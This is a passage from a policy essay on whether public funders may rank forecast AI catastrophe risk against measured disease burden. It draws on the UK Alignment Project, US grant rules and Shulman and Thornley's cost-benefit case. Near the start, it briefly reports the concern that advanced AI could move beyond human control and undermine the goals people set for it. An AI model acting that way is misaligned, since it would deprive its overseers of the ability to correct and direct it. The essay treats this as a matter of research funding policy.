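The UK Government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* justifies the fund by arguing that current methods of controlling AI will probably not be good enough for more capable systems, and that a system beyond human control could have serious consequences worldwide. It also argues that people will adopt AI faster if they trust it, and that this will help Britain compete. The institute's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, adds that small-scale experiments already show signs that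 advanced AI could undermine the goals people set for it. Neither document gives a probability of catastrophe or an expected number of deaths.

The AI Security Institute also chose the projects without using a burden figure. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and team quality, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants. These criteria resemble those NIH uses for medical research, which also leave out burden.

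By then the fund had grown to £27 million, some of it private money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which have a commercial interest in AI that customers trust. Other governments also take part. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that four researchers in Canada received grants through the project, and that the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme funded Amii's two projects.

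The sum is small compared with the $112 million that NIH spent in 2019 on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which received the least per DALY of any disease in the committee's table. The AI Security Institute had planned to open another round in the summer of 2026. According to its website for the project, *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme in 2026 is now unlikely, although other academic grants should follow. The grants made so far are too recent for anyone to know whether they have made AI safer.

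Without a burden figure, the institute avoided an argument about whether the risk was 0.1% or 10%. But it also could not show that £27 million was the right amount, or that the next million would do more good there than in stroke research. To make that comparison, a committee needs at least a rough estimate of the risk.

### Whether these cases are precedents for AI

An opponent can accept this history and still deny that it supports the AI row, because it concerns kinds of harm that had already occurred. Influenza had caused several pandemics before Fan and colleagues estimated its expected toll, and doctors were treating resistant infections before KPMG made its forecast. In 1976 the flu virus had already passed between people, and officials knew what a similar one had done in 1918. People had to judge how often these harms would occur or how large they would become. For AI, they would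 also have to judge whether the harm can happen at all.

This difference affects how large the error could be. The estimate of 10 million deaths from drug resistance may be about five times too high, and critics could identify the steps that had probably inflated it. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' and concerned participants' forecasts of AI catastrophe still differed by a factor of more than 100 after eight weeks of discussion, and no hospital data could show which side was wrong.

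Supporters can reply that the difference is one of degree. Much of the expected toll from influenza comes from pandemics that nobody has seen, and RAND's team gave a yearly probability for an eruption that no one has witnessed in recorded history. Researchers have also partly observed mechanisms of AI catastrophe, for example in the experiments that the AI Security Institute cites.

The reply is right that funders have never required an exact precedent, but it is less convincing about the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe. A pandemic worse than that of 1918 would spread in ways epidemiologists already study, and geologists can look for more ash from past eruptions. The AI experiments support one step in a longer argument, and nobody knows how to derive a yearly probability from their results.

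The influenza estimate is therefore a precedent for putting expected deaths beside counted ones, but only where past events support at least part of the probability. The drug resistance forecast gives the AI row little support, because people were already dying of resistant infections, and its history is mainly a warning about headline numbers. The 1976 programme is a precedent for acting on an unquantified judgement, though its results favour steps a government can easily reverse. The UK's register shows that officials can use rough likelihood bands for events with little evidence, but the government has not yet applied them to an AI catastrophe.

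The objection does not apply to RAND's recommendations or the Alignment Project, because they concern AI itself. Both support public research on AI risk, and neither depends on a probability of catastrophe. A committee could cite precedent for funding such research, but not for ranking AI by expected deaths in a table of diseases.

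## What a public funder must be able to justify

Governments have paid for research on AI risk without stating a probability of catastrophe, but this does not establish whether a funder may use such a probability to divide a budget. Critics who call a decision made that way illegitimate can mean three things. They may mean that it is unlawful because the agency broke a rule that binds it. They may mean that officials decided unfairly, for instance by letting an applicant help to choose the criteria. Or they may mean that nobody could justify the decision to the people it disadvantages, in this case mostly patients with diseases that the money would otherwise have been used to study.

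A decision can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, an official might have full legal discretion to fund a friend's laboratory, but doing so would be unfair. A committee that treats every applicant fairly might still rely on a number it cannot explain.

### Explaining a grant to the people who lose money

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a policymaker who acts on a forecaster's odds has to explain them to the public, and that only the forecaster can supply the explanation. By contrast, a tipster who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because anyone can ignore the tip. Narayanan and Kapoor derive the policymaker's duty from a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.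 The duty is stronger when a policy imposes large burdens that fall unevenly. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would require companies and users to give up something valuable because of a speculative risk.

A grant restricts nobody in this way. Taxes are compulsory, but people would owe the same amount if the money went to stroke research. The philosopher John Rawls applied his influential idea of public reason mainly to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, and a single research grant is neither.

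The point about uneven costs still applies. Taking $10 million for AI research from NIH's 2019 spending on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease would have cut that disease's funding by 9%. Taking the same sum from HIV/AIDS would have cut its funding by 0.3%. People with lung disease could fairly ask why the money should come from research on their condition, and a panel's 1% forecast of AI catastrophe would be a poor answer.

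Patients could not fairly demand that every belief behind a grant be uncontroversial. Reviewers often fund a trial because a disputed theory of a disease might be right, even though reasonable scientists reject it. If such disagreement were enough to block a grant, funders could pay for very little early research. A funder could better answer the patients by giving the range of forecasts, the probability of AI catastrophe above which the project is worth its cost, and the reasons for thinking the risk is above that level. Patients who still disagreed could then see what the disagreement is about.

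Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts need less justification when the stakes of a policy are lower. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A grant to study whether AI systems follow instructions reliably would qualify, since reliability is useful even if there is no catastrophe to prevent, but a grant for a shelter against hostile AI would not. One reader of their essay replied that policies should also turn out well if the risk is high, which their test does not require.

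Narayanan and Kapoor also separate usable forecasts from unusable ones by how well the organisers explain them. They praise the 2022 tournament for publishing its participants' reasoning, and they advise policymakers to ignore surveys that only add up researchers' answers. They were unimpressed by the tournament's reasons, one of which was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet, because computers run faster in the cold. But a committee that reads such reasons can at least judge how much to rely on the forecast.

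### A row for anyone with a number

Opponents also fear that accepting one forecast would mean accepting all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. If the landing killed a tenth of humanity, the claim would imply 656 million expected deaths, 80 times the figure that LEAP's median gives for rapid AI progress by 2030. A funder that accepted forecasts without justification would have to rank an alien landing first.

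The best reply is that the funder can control how forecasts are produced. It can require that someone other than the claimant choose the panel, that the question specify a death toll and a date, and that the panel publish its reasons. Such a panel would probably put the probability of a catastrophe caused by aliens close to zero.

The funder can also ask the same panel for the total risk from all causes and require its estimates for individual threats to fit within that total. In LEAP's rapid scenario, AI accounts for about two-thirds of the 15% total for 2100, so all other threats, however many people propose, would have to share the remaining five percentage points. IHME similarly scales its estimates for separate diseases to match total deaths, but its total rests largely on counted deaths, while the panel's is another judgement. The rule would stop added threats from raising the combined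 risk without limit, but it would not correct a panel that exaggerates every risk, including the total.

It would also leave an unfairness that supporters of the AI row tend to overlook. Forecasting tournaments take months and cost money, and AI risk has wealthy donors such as Open Philanthropy. Even a large threat would have no panel, and therefore no row, if it had no donor. To make the process fair, the funder would have to pay for the panels itself and choose the threats by a published rule.

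### Forecasters who apply for the money

People who study AI catastrophe are an obvious choice for a forecasting panel, but they are also likely to apply for the grants that a high forecast would justify. Disease research has a milder form of this conflict of interest. Heart specialists advise on priorities for heart research, but their beliefs don't affect the number of heart attacks, whereas the AI estimate would consist entirely of the panel's beliefs.

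A funder can require panellists to declare their interests, bar them from applying for grants for a few years, and publish the result with and without those who have a stake. Suppose 30 of 100 panellists hope for AI safety grants and forecast 10%, while the other 70 forecast 1%. Excluding the 30 leaves the median at 1% but lowers the mean from 3.7% to 1%. A burden table needs expected deaths, which depend on the mean, so a conflict of interest can distort it even when the median doesn't change.

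These rules address financial interests but not sincere belief, since researchers who are worried about AI will still be worried after they agree not to apply for grants. Excluding all of them would bias the panel toward lower forecasts. AI company staff also have interests, which could push their forecasts up or down, because a company may want its product to seem powerful to investors and harmless to regulators. The best a funder can do is probably to appoint a mixed panel and publish each subgroup's results, so that readers can see if the forecasts differ tenfold.

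### How the cost of error sets the standard of evidence

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that no standard of evidence is simply the scientific one, though each side sometimes presents its own that way. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide how large a chance of error to tolerate, and that depends on how bad the error would be. People want much stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of such errors inductive risk.

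A manufacturer's decision to throw away a suspect batch depends partly on how much worse it is to sell a bad batch than to discard a good one, which laboratory results can't determine. If selling a poisoned batch is 1,000 times as bad as throwing away a good one, the manufacturer should throw the batch away when the chance of poison is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. If selling faulty buckles is only twice as bad as scrapping good ones, the threshold is one in three.

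The philosopher Richard Jeffrey answered in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to others, as AI forecasters do. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability accepts that the evidence supports that figure, and could be wrong about that too. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas showed that scientists make risky choices even earlier. In studies of the pollutant dioxin, pathologists had to decide whether ambiguous slides of rat liver showed tumours. AI forecasts involve comparable choices about which deaths to attribute to AI and whose answers to pool.

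An opponent who wants a track record or a reference class before admitting a forecast is therefore choosing to risk missing a real threat in order to avoid false alarms. That may be the right choice, but defending it requires comparing the harm each error would do. Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about restrictions on AI provides part of that defence, but it is a weaker argument against a modest grant. Supporters of such a grant also have to consider the patients the money could have saved if the grant is wasted.

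Douglas also argues that values may affect how much evidence a person demands but may not take the place of evidence. A forecaster who believes the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% but reports 1% because so much is at stake breaks this rule. The exaggeration also counts the stakes twice, because the expected burden already includes them.

### What binds US agencies

Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, issued in May 2025, is the rule that comes closest to forbidding an AI row. In it, the White House criticizes officials for misusing worst-case assumptions. For example, the fisheries service had proposed limits on lobster fishing based on a projection for right whales that the service itself thought was very likely wrong. Several agencies had also used a climate scenario in which the world burns more coal than anyone expects to be able to mine.

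The order requires federal employees to be open about how likely their scenarios are. It allows them to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only where the law requires it or where the scenarios are "otherwise pertinent to the agency's action". The order gives no figure for "highly unlikely". LEAP's forecast of 0.08% under slow progress would probably qualify as highly unlikely, but its forecast of 1% under rapid progress might not. Rudner's point also applies here, because nobody can decide what is "overly" precautionary without weighing how serious each error would be.

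An agency could defend an AI row under this wording. The White House order criticizes officials for treating an unlikely outcome as if they expected it, whereas an expected burden multiplies the outcome by its low probability. The exception for pertinent scenarios is also broad. The order doesn't mention expert elicitation, but it directs agencies to document how uncertainty carries through a model and to judge evidence by criteria including study design, replicability and peer review. By those standards, an estimate of 8.2 million expected deaths would do badly as a bare figure and better as a range with its assumptions stated.

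The order covers the science behind all agency decisions, including grants, but not their "non-scientific aspects". Agency heads can ask for waivers, and they decide whether the order applies to matters of national security. A defence agency might therefore use a forecast that a health agency felt obliged to leave out.

For grants, a second order, the White House's *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025), matters more. It directs applicants to commit to Gold Standard Science and requires awards, where applicable, to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". Political appointees must use their own judgement and may treat peer review only as advice. An appointee could fund AI safety research without any forecast, or refuse to fund it whatever the forecast. Whether such a grant is lawful under this order depends more on the president's priorities than on how the agency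 estimated the risk.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies' spending and regulations, has proposed making much of this a general rule. According to Brownstein's *"Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance" Proposed Rule Summary* (2026), OMB published the proposal with 41 grant-making offices and agencies on 29 May 2026. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, notes that the proposal builds on the Gold Standard Science order and would require grants to include benchmarks for measuring progress. Progress could be hard to measure for research meant to prevent an event that probably won't happen even without the research.

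Congress has blocked OMB's proposed grantmaking rule until 11 December 2026, according to a think tank's *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026). The block stops OMB from finalising the rule but does not repeal the executive orders. *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, a campaign page from the biologists' association AIBS, warns that some agencies are already writing parts of the proposal into their own policies, although the National Science Foundation dropped the provisions based only on the proposal. Another campaign page, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, reports that in early December none of the proposed funding bills would have extended the block.

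### Expert judgement in cost-benefit guidance

OMB's Circular A-4 tells agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. It would apply to a rule restricting AI models but not to a research grant, though it is still evidence of what the government accepts in its own analysis. Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, notes that the 2003 circular and its 2023 revision both deny that a formula can produce a good analysis, and both call for "competent professional judgment". The 2003 text recommends asking experts for probability distributions where data are missing. Where the science is too uncertain even for that, it lets analysts present separate scenarios without probabilities. Its requirements are stricter when the stakes are higher. Resources for the Future's *Not a Sure Thing* notes that it requires an uncertainty analysis for rules with annual costs or benefits above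 $1 billion.

The 2023 revision of Circular A-4 added some ideas that would suit AI risk. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) reports that the revision told agencies to display important unquantified effects prominently, encouraged pilot projects and data collection where benefits are uncertain, and allowed agencies in some cases to count effects on people abroad. OMB withdrew the revision early in 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text. Both versions allowed expert judgement, so the withdrawal did not rule it out. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) had already called the 2003 guidance vague about catastrophes whose probability nobody can quantify with reasonable confidence. Cordes, one of the eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, still thinks the circular needs revising (*Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect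 the Advances in Scholarship*, 2026).

Circular A-94, which covers federal spending, is closer to the committee's problem than A-4 but gets far less attention. OMB received 50 public comments on its 2023 draft of A-94, compared with 4,492 on A-4. OMB had not withdrawn the new A-94 when Robinson wrote in May 2025. A-94 encourages benefit-cost analysis of federal investments, but NIH's published criteria for choosing grants do not include one.

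Some agencies also have guidance on expert elicitation. The Environmental Protection Agency's guidance (EPA 2013) covers good practice and when elicitation is worth using. A draft paper on uncertainty from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, has an appendix on elicitation. An American health funder that used a structured panel would therefore be using an existing method.

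British guidance gives experts a firmer role in choosing projects. Under the Higher Education and Research Act 2017, ministers must have regard to the Haldane principle, under which decisions on individual research proposals should follow an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, such as peer review. For spending in general, the Treasury has long advised officials in its Green Book to calculate switching values. A switching value is the level an uncertain input would have to reach to change the decision, such as the 1.2% probability at which the hypothetical AI grant overtakes the health programme.

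### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case

Supporters can also argue that governments already have a publicly accepted way to value small risks to many people, and that this method favours spending to prevent catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, apply it to a set of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates to calculate a 17% chance of one from these three sources over a century, or about 1.85% per decade.

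They expect the measures to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. If everyone is equally exposed and the world has fewer than 9 billion people, a catastrophe kills at least 5/9 of Americans. The cut therefore saves about

0.001 × 5/9 × 330,000,000 ≈ 180,000

US agencies value a saved life by studying what people will pay, or how much extra salary they demand, for small changes in their risk of dying. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, the American lives saved on average would be worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

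That is still well above the cost. They think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, and with milder assumptions about discounting and the value of a life, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The method is easier to justify to the public because it values safety by citizens' own choices. Shulman and Thornley contrast it with a strong form of longtermism that treats the loss of all future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. A government that acted on that view would have to raise taxes and cut medical care for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters would not keep it in office. The method does not depend on that view, and the benefit is $517 billion even if only Americans alive today are counted.

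Shulman and Thornley's argument still depends on a judgement about how much the measures would reduce risk. They support their figure of 0.1 percentage points by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and finding it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, but they don't derive the figure from evidence about the measures. If the true reduction is below about 0.06 points, the package fails their test. For pandemics, but not for AI, they offer a second argument that uses the cost and observed frequency of outbreaks like COVID-19 and doesn't require forecasting anything unprecedented.

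The AI part can be tested separately. They expect AI safety and governance to cost up to $10 billion. On their conservative assumptions, that spending breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. It would have to remove only about 0.15% of the decade's risk on Ord's estimate of AI risk (10% over a century), but about a tenth of it on the median estimate of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration (0.12% by 2100). The comparison is rough, since an existential catastrophe need not kill exactly 5 billion people, but it shows that a sceptic would need the research to be far more effective than someone who accepts Ord's estimate would to support the spending.

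Health economists might reach a different result because they measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of life in full health. Shulman and Thornley calculate that at $100,000 per QALY the 0.1-point cut is worth $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, a figure American researchers often cite, it would be worth $206 billion and the package as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test. They reply that the $50,000 threshold dates from the 1990s and has no particular authority.

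This case doesn't settle the committee's decision, for two reasons. First, the calculation uses citizens' valuation of safety but experts' estimates of the risk, and a taxpayer who thinks the risk is zero would pay nothing to reduce it. Shulman and Thornley call a policy democratically acceptable if a government could adopt it and stay in office, which is a weaker condition than giving reasons that those affected could accept. Second, a project worth more than it costs may still be worth less than the stroke trial it replaces. Shulman and Thornley write mainly for legislators, who can enlarge the budget, whereas the committee has a fixed sum to allocate.

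### Four ways to admit a forecast

A funder that uses forecasts must still decide how much influence to give them. The table compares four arrangements by what each side would have to accept.

| Arrangement | What supporters of the AI row concede | What opponents concede |
|---|---|---|
| Same table as diseases | The forecast must meet rules on panels, dates and conflicts of interest | A judged probability can compete directly with counted deaths |
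| Separate table with ranges | AI has no rank among diseases | Officials should see the forecast when they set budgets |
| Capped reserve | Spending stays small even if the risk is high | Some money may go to harms that nobody has measured |
| Grounds for research on the evidence only | The forecast cannot justify work meant to lower the risk | Disagreement among forecasters is a reason to spend money |

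Putting measured and forecast deaths in the same table makes them easiest to compare, but it is also where mistakes would do the most harm. Suppose a funder divided its money between foodborne disease and AI in proportion to yearly deaths. AI would get about 9% of the money under LEAP's forecast for slow progress and about 54% under its forecast for rapid progress. The practical effect would be smaller, because few funders divide money so mechanically and NIH's spending follows disease burden only loosely. Patients who lost funding would still have the strongest complaint under this arrangement, because a single column would hide that one figure is based on death certificates and the other on opinion.

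A separate table removes that complaint and fits the American order's requirement for openness about uncertainty. Each entry could give the range of forecasts, the panel's interests and the switching value, and should also state what precautions the panel assumed. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI has no natural baseline without safety work, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway. If forecasters give a low number because they expect a lot of safety research, a funder that cut the research because of that number would remove the reason it was low. The weakness of a separate table is that officials can ignore it, and supporters may feel that a table nobody reads is little better than an empty cell.

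Under a capped reserve, the funder sets aside a fixed share of its budget for threats with no measured burden. With a budget of $1 billion and a cap of 1%, disease research loses at most $10 million, even if the forecasts are a thousand times too high. New claimants compete with one another for the reserve instead of taking more from disease research, which weakens the floodgates objection. But the forecasts don't determine whether the cap should be 0.1%, 1% or 5%. If the risk is 10%, the cap also guarantees that the funder will spend too little on it, so the cap would need a review date.

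The most cautious arrangement uses forecasts only to justify studies that would improve them. Take the earlier choice between AI research that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk and health spending that saves 1,000 lives. Suppose the committee thinks there is a 95% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 5% chance that it is 10%. The AI research would then save 418 lives on average, so the committee chooses the health programme. If a study could first reveal the true risk, the committee would switch to AI research in the 5% case, and the average would rise to

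0.95 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 8,200 = 1,360 lives.

The study would be worth 360 lives if it left enough money for the choice that follows. A study with only a 1 in 20 chance of giving the answer would be worth 18 lives. The second figure may be more realistic, since the adversarial collaboration expected even its best questions to narrow the gap between opponents only slightly.

This arrangement is the easiest for opponents to accept, because others can check the results of studies of how AI systems behave. But it still depends on subjective probabilities. The study is valuable because the committee gives the high forecast a 5% chance, and if that chance were 0.1%, even a perfect study would be worth only about seven lives. Supporters worry that a funder could go on commissioning studies for years and never pay for work that lowers the risk. The committee can guard against this by stating in advance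 which results would move AI research into the main budget and which would end the funding.
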